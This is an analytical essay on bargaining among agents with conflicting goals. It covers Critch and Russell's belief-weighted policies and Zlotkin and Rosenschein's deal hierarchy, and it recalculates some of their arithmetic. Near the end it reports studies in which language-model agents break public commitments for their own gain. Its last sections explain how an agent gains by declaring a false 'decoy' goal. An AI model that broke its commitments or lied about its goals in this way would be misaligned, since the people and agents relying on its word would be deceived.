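In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20, and tossing a fair coin for the whole cake would give each an expected 15. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

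No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot always gives her the whole cake. If her weight is below 1/3, the robot always gives the whole cake to Bob, and between those values it always splits the cake. At either boundary, two of these options tie, but even if the robot uses the colour to choose between them, one principal still expects at most 20.

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes the policies that do work. At each step, the machine chooses the action that maximizes

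$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid a)\,E_1[U_1] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o \mid a)\,E_2[U_2].$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the initial weights, and $P_j(o \mid a)$ is the probability that principal $j$'s beliefs assigned to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions. $E_j[U_j]$ is the utility principal $j$ would expect from now on, according to its own beliefs. A principal gains influence when its beliefs predict the observations better than the other's do.

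The proof begins with the machine's ability to choose between policies at random, which makes the achievable pairs of expected utilities a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the two principals' expected utilities, each calculated using that principal's own beliefs. The proof then treats the weights as probabilities in an imaginary problem with a single owner. A hidden coin decides whether the world works as the first principal believes or as the second does, and the machine receives that principal's utility. Under the best policy for this problem, the machine updates the probabilities of the two worlds by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and those updates are the changes in weight.

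If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If the principals had the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

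Critch and Russell suggest that making such implicit bets explicit could make contracts and treaties more attractive. Critch was mainly motivated by a case in which two nations consider sharing a powerful AI system. If they cannot agree on how it should behave, each may rush to build its own, with less attention to safety.

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This seems to conflict with Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976, which says that people who start from the same prior cannot hold different opinions about an event once those opinions are common knowledge. A reader's summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Servant of Many Masters*, raises this problem, and a commenter replies that the principals may have started from different priors. That answer is consistent with the theorem, but it means that the gains from betting depend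 on a disagreement that evidence and discussion have not yet removed.

### How the shared machine behaves

Desai, Critch and Russell tested a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). The agent moves across a grid with two types of goal square, one for each principal. The first principal believes that every move goes as intended, while the second believes that the ground is slippery and each move fails with probability 0.2.

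In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first principal's goal after eight successful moves in a row. Each success multiplies the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about 6. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. A principal that is completely certain therefore risks losing all its influence after a single surprise.

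Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position in each run to estimate how the losing principal would view its prospects. The second principal remained optimistic until the agent changed direction, when its expected reward dropped sharply. The first principal lost hope immediately after the failed move. So a policy that both principals welcomed at the start can later give one of them a reason to withdraw.

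### Agreement for opposite reasons

The main objection to such bets is older than Critch and Russell's paper. Mongin (2016), in an article written in 1997, argues that unanimous agreement should not always count in favour of a choice. The agreement may be what he calls spurious unanimity, where people want the same thing only because their disagreements about what is good and what is likely cancel out.

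Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of a duel. Both men want to fight because each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. They cannot both be right, and they would not fight if they had similar beliefs. It would be odd for society to approve of the duel on the grounds that both men want it.

The rain bet has the same structure. The robots' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 150 percent, but only one of them will win. An observer who thinks that the chance of rain is 50 percent would give each robot the same chance of winning the bet as of winning a fair coin toss. No single forecast can make the bet better than the coin for both robots, because rain would have to be both more and less likely than 50 percent.

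Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) turn this objection into a test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They count one option as better than another only if everyone prefers it and some single belief could justify all of those preferences. The rain bet counts as better than no deal, because both robots would still gain from it if they both believed that rain had a 50 percent chance. It doesn't count as better than the fair coin, because no single belief about the chance of rain could lead both robots to prefer the bet.

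In *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose another test, in which everyone must prefer the option whichever person's beliefs are used to evaluate it. The rain bet gets the same results under this test. It beats having no deal under both robots' forecasts but does not beat the coin, because by $A_1$'s forecast $A_2$ has only a 20 percent chance of winning.

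The problem remains when people's beliefs are less precise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. It proves that even if everyone holds the same set, a version of the Pareto principle can be incompatible with respecting their tastes, and it attributes impossibility results of this kind to spurious unanimity.

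The objection is weaker for the two robots than for the duellists. A duel may kill someone and would not take place if the men agreed about the odds, whereas the robots need some way to choose a winner in any case. Replacing the coin with a bet leaves the prize intact but favours the better forecaster. If $A_1$ usually predicts the weather more accurately, it will win more than half of such encounters over time, even though $A_2$ believes the odds favour it each time. Two self-interested agents may still choose the bet, since each believes the bet improves its own chances. A designer who wants them to have equal chances should use a coin.

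## A task both agents need, done before the coin toss

Two agents whose goals exclude each other may still want some of the same things. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe an encounter in which a table has a single block in slot 2 and a stack of two blocks in slot 4. $A_1$ wants the single block in slot 3 and $A_2$ wants it in slot 1, so no state satisfies both. But both agents also want the stack in slot 4 reversed.

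Moving the single block takes 2 operations. Reversing the stack takes an agent working alone 8 operations, because it can hold only one block at a time and has to set both aside before bringing them back in the opposite order. Each agent would therefore need 10 operations to reach its goal alone. Two agents can reverse the stack in 4 operations if each picks up one block and they put them down in the new order.

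Suppose the goal is worth 12 to each agent. If they toss a fair coin immediately, the winner does all 10 operations and gains 2, the loser gains nothing, and each expects to gain 1. But whoever wins will need the stack reversed, so they can reverse it together first and then toss for the single block. Each does 2 operations on the stack, and the winner does 2 more on the single block. The winner gains 12 − 2 − 2 = 8 and the loser loses 2, so each expects to gain 3.

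The agents do the shared work before the toss, while both have a reason to do it. After the toss, the loser would have no use for a reversed stack and would help only if it had promised to.

### The semi-cooperative deal

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this arrangement a semi-cooperative deal and write it as a triple $(t, J, q)$. The agents first carry out a joint plan $J$ that takes the world from the starting state $s$ to an intermediate state $t$. The plan may include a lottery over who takes which role. In state $t$ they toss a coin that $A_1$ wins with probability $q$. The winner continues alone to its own goal, and the loser stands aside.

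Write $q_1 = q$ and $q_2 = 1 - q$ for the two agents' chances of winning. When the goals exclude each other, the utility of the deal to agent $i$ is

$$q_i\big(w_i - c(J)_i - c(t \to G_i)\big) - (1 - q_i)\,c(J)_i \;=\; q_i\big(w_i - c(t \to G_i)\big) - c(J)_i .$$

The left-hand side treats winning and losing separately. A winner receives the worth of its goal, $w_i$, minus the cost of its role in the shared work, $c(J)_i$, and the cost of finishing alone from state $t$, $c(t \to G_i)$. A loser receives nothing and still incurs $c(J)_i$. Because an agent incurs $c(J)_i$ whether it wins or loses, that term is outside the bracket on the right-hand side and is not multiplied by the chance of winning.

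### The example's arithmetic

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the expected utility of the deal with the shared stack as 4, but it should be 3. They calculate ½(12 − 2 − 2), which subtracts the shared work only if the agent wins the toss, whereas their own formula gives ½(12 − 2) − 2 = 3.

Counting operations confirms the lower figure. Exactly one agent gets its goal, so the two utilities add up to 12 minus the number of operations performed. The stack takes 4 operations and the single block takes 2, which leaves 6 units, or 3 each. For each agent to expect 4, they would have to do everything in 4 operations.

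Elsewhere in the paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein apply the formula correctly to the same kind of encounter. With a worth of 10 they get an expected utility of ½(10 − 2) − 2 = 2, and with a worth of 8 they get 1. The correction does not affect their conclusion, since 3 is still well above the 1 from an immediate toss.

If each goal is worth 8, neither agent would gain by achieving its goal alone, because that would take 10 units of work. An immediate coin toss would not help, since the winner would still have no reason to carry out its plan. Sharing the work on the stack before the toss makes a deal possible. If each goal is worth $w$, each agent's expected gain is $(w-6)/2$, which is positive whenever $w$ is above 6.

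Each agent may be better off than if it were alone. An agent whose goal is worth 12 would gain 2 alone, but expects to gain 3 with a rival present. If the goal is worth more than 14, the agent would do better alone, because the saving on the stack no longer makes up for the risk of losing the toss.

### Why the coin may no longer be fair

For an immediate toss, the product-maximizing rule gives even odds whatever the agents' net worths. Shared work changes this. Let $n_i$ be what agent $i$ would gain by winning once the shared work is done, $w_i - c(t \to G_i)$, and let $k_i$ be its cost for that work. For a given joint plan, the rule selects the $q$ that maximizes

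$$(q\,n_1 - k_1)\big((1-q)\,n_2 - k_2\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = \frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{k_1}{n_1} - \frac{k_2}{n_2}\right).$$

The odds are even only if both agents stake the same fraction of what they could win. Suppose $A_1$'s goal is worth 12 and $A_2$'s is worth 7. Once the stack is reversed, winning brings 10 to $A_1$ and 5 to $A_2$. The 2 operations each agent performs before the toss are a fifth of $A_1$'s prize and two fifths of $A_2$'s, so the formula gives $A_1$ a 40 percent chance. The agents' expected gains are then 2 and 1, with a product of 2. A fair coin would give them 3 and 0.5, with a product of only 1.5. Since the worth of an agent's goal now affects its odds, the agent again has a reason to misstate that worth.

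### Giving up a state that satisfies both

Semi-cooperative deals were meant for conflicts, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that agents should sometimes use them even when some state satisfies both goals.

The example uses five copies of the compromise encounter with the gray blocks, side by side in slots 1 to 15. Each agent keeps its earlier goal in all five copies, and both also want the two-block stacks in slots 16 and 17 reversed. An agent alone would need 2 operations for each copy and 8 for each stack, 26 in all. The goal is worth exactly 26 to each agent.

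The agents can meet both goals. They first reverse the two stacks together, which takes each agent 4 operations. Each copy then takes an agent 4 operations on average, because one role takes 6 and the other takes 2. The total is 4 + 20 = 24 operations per agent, which leaves each with an expected utility of 2.

Alternatively, they can reverse the stacks and then toss a fair coin for the five copies. The winner needs only 10 more operations, 2 for each copy. It gains 26 − 4 − 10 = 12, and the loser loses 4. Each agent's expected gain is 4, twice as much as from the deal that was certain to meet both goals.

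The total work makes the result less strange. Meeting both goals takes 48 operations and meeting one takes 18, so satisfying the second agent as well would take the pair another 30 operations, more than the 26 that agent's goal is worth.

If each agent values its goal at $w$, meeting both goals gives each agent $w - 24$, and the coin toss gives each $w/2 - 9$. These are equal when $w = 30$.

| Worth of the goal to each agent | Expected utility if both goals are met | Expected utility if they reverse the stacks, then toss |
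|---|---|---|
| 18 | −6 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 3 |
| 26 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 16 | 11 |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a borderline situation, which arises because the worth is low relative to the cost. Once the worth is high enough, agents choose to meet both goals even if the protocol allows a toss.

### Theorem 4

A deal could also meet both goals only some of the time, depending on who wins, but by Theorem 4 this brings no extra gain. If a semi-cooperative deal is in the negotiation set and at least one of the possible winners would bring the world to a state that satisfies both goals, then some deal that always meets both goals gives each agent the same utility as the semi-cooperative deal does.

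The proof has two cases. In one, both agents' goals are met whoever wins the toss, so the toss determines only who does the remaining work. The agents could get the same result from an ordinary joint plan with a lottery over roles.

Now suppose that both goals are met if $A_1$ wins but not if $A_2$ wins. $A_2$ would rather lose, because $A_1$ would then achieve $A_2$'s goal without further work from $A_2$. $A_1$ would rather win, because otherwise it gets nothing. Both therefore do at least as well if $A_1$ is certain to win. The original deal was already Pareto optimal, so this change cannot make either of them better off, and the two deals must be equivalent.

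A semi-cooperative deal can therefore improve on the deals that meet both goals only if it never meets both. In the five-copy encounter, the agents double their expected utility by ensuring that one of them will not achieve its goal.

### One protocol for all encounters

Semi-cooperative deals also work outside conflicts, so agents do not have to identify the type of encounter before choosing how to negotiate. In their 1990 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed a unified negotiation protocol for all cases, which applies the product-maximizing rule to the whole set of semi-cooperative deals. An expanded journal version, *Cooperation and Conflict Resolution via Negotiation Among Autonomous Agents in Noncooperative Domains* (1991), arranged the types of deal in a hierarchy.

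A deal that meets both goals fits into this set if $t$ is the final state. The agents still toss the coin, but neither wants to change anything afterwards. The utility formula then needs one more term, because a loser may find that the final state satisfies it anyway:

$$\text{Utility}_i = q_i\big(w_i - c(t \to G_i)\big) + (1-q_i)\,W_i(f_j) - c(J)_i .$$

Here $f_j$ is the state that results if the other agent wins. $W_i(f_j)$ equals $w_i$ if that state is also in $G_i$, and zero otherwise. In a true conflict $W_i(f_j)$ is always zero, which gives the earlier formula.

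Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that agents will certainly do no worse with the larger set of deals, since it contains all the old ones. This is true of the product of their utilities, but one agent can end up worse off. Suppose that in the five-copy encounter the goals are worth 32 to $A_1$ and 26 to $A_2$. If the protocol allows only deals that meet both goals, each agent gets a utility of 5. If it also allows a toss after the shared work, the odds that maximize the product give $A_1$ 6.25 and $A_2$ about 4.5. The product rises from 25 to about 28, so the rule selects the toss, although $A_2$ would have done better under the narrower protocol.

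### What the loser is left with

The loser of a semi-cooperative deal has done work without gaining anything, whereas the loser of an immediate toss is no worse off than if the agents had never met. In the five-copy encounter, the loser of the semi-cooperative deal has performed 4 operations and both stacks are now the way it wanted them, but this partial result has no value to it because its goal is all-or-nothing.

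The agent that loses the toss also has a stronger temptation to cheat. Each agent is 10 operations from a goal worth 12 before they reverse the stack in slot 4, and only 2 operations away afterwards. A loser that takes the single block anyway would gain 10 units from that point on, compared with 2 if it had broken its promise after an immediate toss. The deal therefore depends even more on binding commitments than an immediate toss does. Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave deals that need no enforcement to future work.

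### How a cautious agent would choose

All these comparisons use expected utility, with each operation counting the same whether an agent is ahead or behind. An agent that dislikes risk might prefer the deal that meets both goals.

That deal also involves some luck, because the agents cannot divide five heavy roles equally. In the most even division, one agent takes three and gains nothing, and the other takes two and gains 4. A cautious agent in the five-copy encounter therefore compares an even chance of 0 or 4 with an even chance of −4 or 12. If it looks only at the worst case, it chooses to meet both goals.

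A less extreme test is to count losses more heavily than gains. For people, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of this weight from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. If the loser counts its 4 wasted operations as a loss and gives them this weight, the toss is worth

$$\tfrac12(12 - 1.955 \times 4) \approx 2.09,$$

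against 2 for meeting both goals. The two deals tie at a weight of exactly 2, which lies inside the 95 percent interval that Brown and colleagues report. An agent as loss-averse as the average person would thus be almost indifferent between them, even though the toss has twice the expected utility.

Economists often model risk aversion with a utility function that flattens as gains grow, such as $u(x) = 1 - e^{-ax}$, where a larger $a$ means more caution. The agent then prefers to meet both goals once $a$ exceeds about 0.07. Moderate caution is enough to reverse the choice, since an agent at that level would be indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5.8.

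The deal with the shared stack holds up better. With a worth of 12, reversing the stack first gives an even chance of 8 or −2, while an immediate toss gives an even chance of 2 or 0. An agent would have to count losses three times as heavily as gains before it preferred the immediate toss. With a worth of 8, the alternative is no deal, and counting losses twice as heavily as gains is enough to make the agent refuse.

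Designers have a good reason to ignore risk if their agents will face many encounters like the five-copy one. Over 100 of them, an agent gains about 200 units by meeting both goals and about 400 by tossing a coin. It would gain less than 200 by tossing only if it won fewer than 38 tosses, and the probability of that is below 1 percent. This argument does not apply to an agent that faces a single large conflict.

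Designers also don't always choose their agents' attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures how risky language models judge a situation to be and, separately, how they then act. Most models kept the same relative attitude across very different tasks, but attitudes differed between models. Two agents built on different models could therefore disagree about which deal is better, even with identical goals and costs.

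Risk aversion also affects the terms an agent can get. When the parties bargain over riskless outcomes, Nash's theory predicts that the more risk-averse party gets less. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that the more risk-averse party can get more if a lottery may leave a party worse off than no agreement. The other side then has to offer better terms to make the risk acceptable. Rausser and Simon (2016) argue that the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile and can disappear when one party is more risk-averse over almost all lotteries but not all.

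The shared stack meets Roth and Rothblum's condition, since the loser ends 2 units below its starting point. Suppose each agent's goal is worth 12, $A_2$ is risk-neutral, and $A_1$ counts losses double. Winning is still worth 8 to $A_1$, but losing now counts as −4. The product-maximizing rule then raises $A_1$'s chance of winning from 50 to about 57 percent.

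## Two opposite swaps: the loser helps the winner

Agents can share work before a coin toss only if some of the work would be useful to both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also describe an encounter with no such work. A table has three slots. Slot 1 is empty, and slots 2 and 3 each hold a stack of two blocks. $A_1$ wants the stack in slot 3 reversed and the stack in slot 2 left as it is. $A_2$ wants the stack in slot 2 reversed and the stack in slot 3 left as it is.

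No state satisfies both agents, because each wants to change the stack that the other wants to keep. They cannot usefully prepare for the toss either. If they reversed the stack in slot 3 beforehand, $A_1$ would already have reached its goal, and $A_2$ would have two stacks to reverse instead of one.

As with the shared stack, one agent needs 8 operations to reverse a stack, but two agents need only 4 because they can hold both blocks at once. Here a lone agent has to set one block aside in slot 1 and put the other temporarily on top of the stack it wants to keep.

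Suppose each agent's goal is worth 10. An agent alone in the world would gain 10 − 8 = 2. If the agents toss a fair coin and the winner does all the work, each expects ½(10 − 8) = 1. But they can instead promise, before the toss, that both will work on whichever stack the winner wants reversed. Each then performs 2 operations, so the winner gains 8 and the loser loses 2. Each agent therefore expects ½(8 − 2) = 3, more than the 2 it would gain with no rival.

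### The multi-plan deal

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this arrangement a multi-plan deal and write it as $(\delta_1, \delta_2, q)$. Here $\delta_1$ is a joint plan that achieves $A_1$'s goal, and $\delta_2$ is a joint plan that achieves $A_2$'s goal. The agents toss a coin that selects $\delta_1$ with probability $q$ and $\delta_2$ otherwise, and both carry out the selected plan. With $q_1 = q$ and $q_2 = 1 - q$, the utility of the deal to agent $i$, whose opponent is $j$, is

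$$\text{Utility}_i = q_i\big(w_i - \text{Cost}_i(\delta_i)\big) - (1 - q_i)\,\text{Cost}_i(\delta_j).$$

The last term is the work that agent $i$ does for its opponent's goal.

Either plan may include a lottery over who takes which role, but the agents can often do without one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that the agents can already adjust how they divide the gains through $q$, so they may not need to be able to swap roles at equal cost. Suppose each operation costs $A_2$ twice as much as it costs $A_1$. Reversing a stack together then costs 2 units for $A_1$ and 4 for $A_2$. If each goal is worth 10, the product-maximizing rule gives $A_2$ a 60 percent chance of winning, which offsets its higher cost. $A_1$ expects 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, and $A_2$ expects 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2.

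### Why a rival can be welcome

The two agents share no goal state, sub-task or useful side effect. But each can offer the other a second hand, which is useful whichever stack they reverse.

Compared with acting alone, an agent in the multi-plan deal achieves its goal only half the time because of the rival, which lowers its expected worth by 5 units. But its expected work falls from 8 operations to 2, a reduction of 6, so it gains one extra unit of utility.

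The same encounter therefore gets three labels in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's classification, depending on which deals the agents may make. If every deal must satisfy both goals, the negotiation set is empty and the encounter is a conflict. If the agents may toss a coin but the winner must finish alone, it is a compromise, because each agent expects a utility of 1 and would prefer to be alone, where it would get 2. If they may also promise to help after the toss, it is cooperative.

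The agents could also reverse both stacks, which would give each half of what it wants. This has no value to them if their goals are all-or-nothing. *Compromise in negotiation* (1996) extends multi-plan deals to agents that value final states by degree, so they can bargain over how fully each is satisfied as well as over the plan. Reversing both stacks would take each agent 4 operations. If each valued the result at more than 7, it would gain more than 3 and prefer this outcome to the toss.

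### When joint work pays

The comparison can be made general. Suppose each goal is worth $w$, an agent working alone would pay $C$ to reach its goal, and each role in a joint plan for either goal costs $r$. With a fair coin, an agent's expected utility is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{alone in the world:} \quad & w - C \\
\text{toss, then solo work:} \quad & (w - C)/2 \\
\text{toss, then joint work:} \quad & w/2 - r .
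\end{aligned}$$

Joint work beats solo work after the toss if $w/2 - r > (w - C)/2$, which simplifies to

$$2r < C .$$

The worth cancels out because exactly one agent gets its goal in either case. Joint work is therefore better when two agents together need less total work than one agent alone. In the example, $2r = 4$ and $C = 8$, so joint work is better. If help only divided the same 8 operations between two agents, it would not raise their expected utility.

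An agent prefers the multi-plan deal to being alone if $w/2 - r > w - C$, or

$$w < 2(C - r) .$$

In the example, the limit is 2(8 − 2) = 12, which is above the worth of 10. If the worth were 14, an agent would rather be alone, because sharing the table would save it 6 units of expected work but take away 7 units of expected worth.

These formulas assume that the agent would do the solo work. If $w$ is below $C$, the agent would do nothing and gain nothing, so the first two entries in the table below are zero.

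| Worth of the goal to each agent | Alone in the world | Toss, then solo work | Toss, then joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The multi-plan deal has positive utility for an agent whenever the worth $w$ is above $2r$. Two agents with contradictory goals are therefore better off together than apart if $w$ lies between $2r$ and $2(C - r)$, which is between 4 and 12 here. This range exists exactly when $2r < C$, meaning that joint work saves some effort. Above the range, each agent would prefer the other to be absent, but when both are present, the multi-plan deal is still better than a coin toss followed by solo work.

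The condition also explains why multi-plan deals would not help the two robots with the white and black blocks. Stacking one block on another takes one pick-up and one put-down, and a second agent cannot reduce that. Similarly, in the encounter with the shared stack, the winner has only a single block left to move once the agents have reversed the stack, and the loser's help cannot reduce those 2 operations.

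Some goals are at the other extreme, where no agent can reach them alone. Suppose two agents want the same heavy table in different rooms, and it takes both of them to carry it. $C$ is then infinite, and a toss that leaves the winner to work alone is useless. If each goal is worth 10 and each role costs 2, a multi-plan deal gives both agents an expected 3, so both gain by cooperating even though their goals conflict.

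Joint work increases the risk. If the winner of the toss works alone, it gains $w - C$ and the loser gains nothing. With joint work, the winner's result exceeds the loser's by the full worth $w$. In the example, the results are 8 and −2 with joint work, compared with 2 and 0 with solo work. An agent that counted losses double would value the multi-plan deal at ½(8 − 4) = 2, the same as it would gain with no rival present, so it would no longer have a reason to welcome its rival.

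### The hierarchy of deals

Zlotkin and Rosenschein arrange their deals in a hierarchy in which each type includes the types before it:

$$\{J\} \subseteq \{J:p\} \subseteq \{(t, \delta, q)\} \subseteq \{(\delta_1, \delta_2, q)\} .$$

A pure deal, $J$, is a joint plan that satisfies both goals and gives each agent a fixed role. A mixed deal, $J:p$, adds the lottery over roles. The other two types are semi-cooperative deals, whose joint plan is written here as $\delta$, and multi-plan deals.

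| Type of deal | What it makes possible | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Meeting both goals with fixed roles | Each agent does its own part |
| Mixed | Evening out unequal roles | Whoever draws the heavier role carries it out |
| Semi-cooperative | Agreement when the goals exclude each other, with shared work before the toss | The loser stands aside |
| Multi-plan | Shared work after the toss | The loser works for a result it does not want |

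To write a semi-cooperative deal as a multi-plan deal, let $\delta_1$ be the shared work followed by $A_1$'s solo plan, and let $\delta_2$ be the same shared work followed by $A_2$'s solo plan. Both forms of the deal have the same expected utilities, because the agents do the shared work whoever wins.

But in the multi-plan version the toss comes before the shared work, so the loser no longer has any reason of its own to do its part. The hierarchy ranks deals by the utilities they make available, on the assumption that agents will keep their promises. If promises are less reliable, the agents should do as much of the work as possible before the toss.

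With the two opposite swaps, the agents cannot do any of the work before the toss, because they don't know which stack to reverse. Hiding the result from the loser wouldn't help either, since the loser could tell who had won from the stack it was working on.

### What keeps the loser working

After the coin toss, the loser does best by leaving, which saves it 2 operations. The winner then has to reverse its stack alone. If each goal is worth 10, the winner gains 2 instead of 8, a loss three times as large as the loser's saving. Stopping halfway would do even more damage, because each agent would be holding one of the two blocks and the winner could not finish without the loser's block.

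If both agents expected the loser to leave, the multi-plan deal would be worth 1 unit to each instead of 3, no more than a toss followed by solo work. Enforcing the promise to help is therefore worth 2 units to each agent, provided they can already rely on the loser to stand aside.

Strategies are in Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. They are in perfect equilibrium if this also holds at every later stage of the game. An agent may benefit from promising before the toss to help the winner, but do better by breaking that promise once it has lost. Zlotkin and Rosenschein generally require only Nash equilibrium and, where that is not enough, add rules such as a penalty for breaking a public commitment. They state that their agents follow the contract after the toss even if doing so is no longer rational.

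Recent experiments suggest that designers cannot take such compliance for granted in language models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested models in one-shot games where they publicly announced an action but were free to take a different one. It found that frontier models easily break these promises for their own benefit. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often agents broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a game based on diners who share a bill, GPT agents broke 96.7 percent of their commitments on average, Llama agents 98.4 percent, and Claude agents 26.7 percent. But in a game about overusing a common resource, Llama agents broke the fewest, 10.1 percent, while Claude agents broke 53.8 percent. A model's record in one game is therefore a poor guide to its record in another.

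Agents sometimes broke fewer promises when a game was repeated. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, the GPT agents broke 97 percent of their commitments in the first round and 5 percent in the last. The Claude agents' rate fell from 100 percent to 8 percent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents meet only once, so the first round is the closer comparison. None of these games tests a multi-plan deal directly, but they show how models behave when nothing enforces their promises.

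A penalty for quitting could keep the loser working without making the promise fully binding. Sandholm and Lesser's *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* proposes contracts that either party can leave by paying the other a fixed amount. It shows that such contracts can be acceptable to both parties even when no fully binding contract would be, because an agent can respond to what happens after it signs.

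In the example, any penalty above 2 is enough to make the loser stay if it has nothing better to do. But suppose the loser could do another job only by leaving. With a penalty of 3, it would leave for a job worth 2, even though its departure reduces the winner's utility by 6. With a penalty of 6, the winner ends up with 8 whether the loser stays or leaves and pays the penalty. The loser then leaves only if the other job is worth more than 4, which is also when leaving increases the agents' combined utility.

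Such penalties require money or some other way to transfer utility, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents do not have. Their designers would have to build them to comply or give someone else the power to punish a loser that breaks the agreement.

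## False goals and threats to wait

In every deal so far, each agent has known what the other wants. If the agents have to announce their goals instead, an agent can sometimes do better by announcing a false one, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein found in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991). In 1996 they worked out examples for true conflicts. Both agents declare their goals simultaneously, and the negotiation then proceeds as if the declarations were true.

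### A decoy goal

One of the examples uses the two opposite swaps, where each agent wants a different stack reversed. The protocol treats the stand-alone cost of a declared goal as its worth, so an honest declaration counts as a worth of 8. Under the multi-plan deal, each agent then expects

$$\tfrac12(8-2) - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2 .$$

Now suppose the top block of $A_2$'s stack is white. $A_1$ claims that having the white block alone in the slot that holds $A_1$'s stack would satisfy its goal equally well. A lone agent could achieve this in 6 operations, by moving two blocks out of the slot and the white one in. $A_1$'s apparent stand-alone cost therefore falls from 8 to 6, and its apparent worth falls with it.

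The agents never carry out this alternative. It would still take two agents 6 operations, because they would have to pick up and put down three blocks, but together they can reverse $A_1$'s stack in 4. If $A_1$ wins the toss, both agents prefer to reverse the stack, which is $A_1$'s real goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the lie an interference decoy.

A decoy that takes far fewer operations would backfire. Two agents never need more operations than one, since one of them can always stand idle. If a lone agent could reach the decoy state in 2 operations, so could the pair, and they would do that instead of reversing the stack. $A_1$ would win the toss and get a state worth nothing to it. A safe decoy has to take fewer operations than the real goal for one agent working alone, but more than the real goal for two working together.

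### How far the coin moves

Let $q$ be the probability that $A_1$ wins. After the lie, the apparent utilities are $6q - 2$ for $A_1$ and $8(1-q) - 2$ for $A_2$. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set $q = 4/7$, which gives each agent an apparent 10/7. But $A_1$'s goal is really worth 8, so its actual utility is

$$8 \cdot \tfrac47 - 2 = \tfrac{18}{7} \approx 2.57 .$$

This figure does not follow from their own rule. A weight of 4/7 makes the apparent utilities equal, whereas the product-maximizing rule selects the $q$ with the highest value of

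$$(6q-2)(6-8q).$$

The derivative is $52 - 96q$, which is zero at $q = 13/24$, or about 54 percent. $A_1$'s actual utility is then $8 \cdot \tfrac{13}{24} - 2 = \tfrac73$, still more than the 2 it would get by being honest.

The two methods agree when agents divide the work on a shared plan by lottery, because one agent takes on whatever work the other sheds. Here they differ because each percentage point of probability is apparently worth more to $A_2$, which declared a worth of 8, than to $A_1$, which declared 6. Raising $A_1$'s chance of winning the coin toss to 4/7 takes more from $A_2$ than it appears to give $A_1$.

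| Declarations and rule | $A_1$'s chance of winning | $A_1$'s actual utility | $A_2$'s actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| $A_1$ lies, apparent utilities equalized | 4/7 | 2.57 | 1.43 |
| $A_1$ lies, product maximized | 13/24 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Both lie in the same way | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

The odds of the coin toss change because, as with the shared stack, the rule favors the agent that seems to stake a larger share of its prize. Each agent performs 2 operations, which is a third of a prize of 6 but a quarter of a prize of 8.

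The two actual utilities add up to 4 in every row, since one agent gets a goal worth 8 and the pair performs 4 operations. Whatever the liar gains, the other agent therefore loses. Lying is the better choice whether or not the other agent lies. It raises an agent's utility from 2 to 2.33 against an honest opponent and from 1.67 to 2 against a liar.

### Passing off a shared task as the other agent's

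A second lie exploits work that both agents need. In the shared-stack encounter, both agents want the stack in slot 4 reversed. If each goal is worth 10, the cost of achieving it alone, honest agents each expect a utility of 2.

$A_1$ can falsely claim that it does not mind which slot the reversed stack ends up in. With that goal, it could build the stack alone in an empty slot with 4 operations instead of 8, so the shared task seems to matter mainly to $A_2$. $A_2$ still insists on slot 4, so the agents reverse the stack there, as $A_1$ really wants.

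Zlotkin and Rosenschein again report a weight of 4/7 and a utility of 18/7 for the liar. They give the apparent stand-alone cost as 6 but use 8 in the formula. With 6, the product-maximizing rule gives $A_1$ a 5/8 chance of winning. $A_1$'s expected utility is then 3 and $A_2$'s is 1, so the lie benefits $A_1$ more than the reported 18/7.

### Why side effects reward lying

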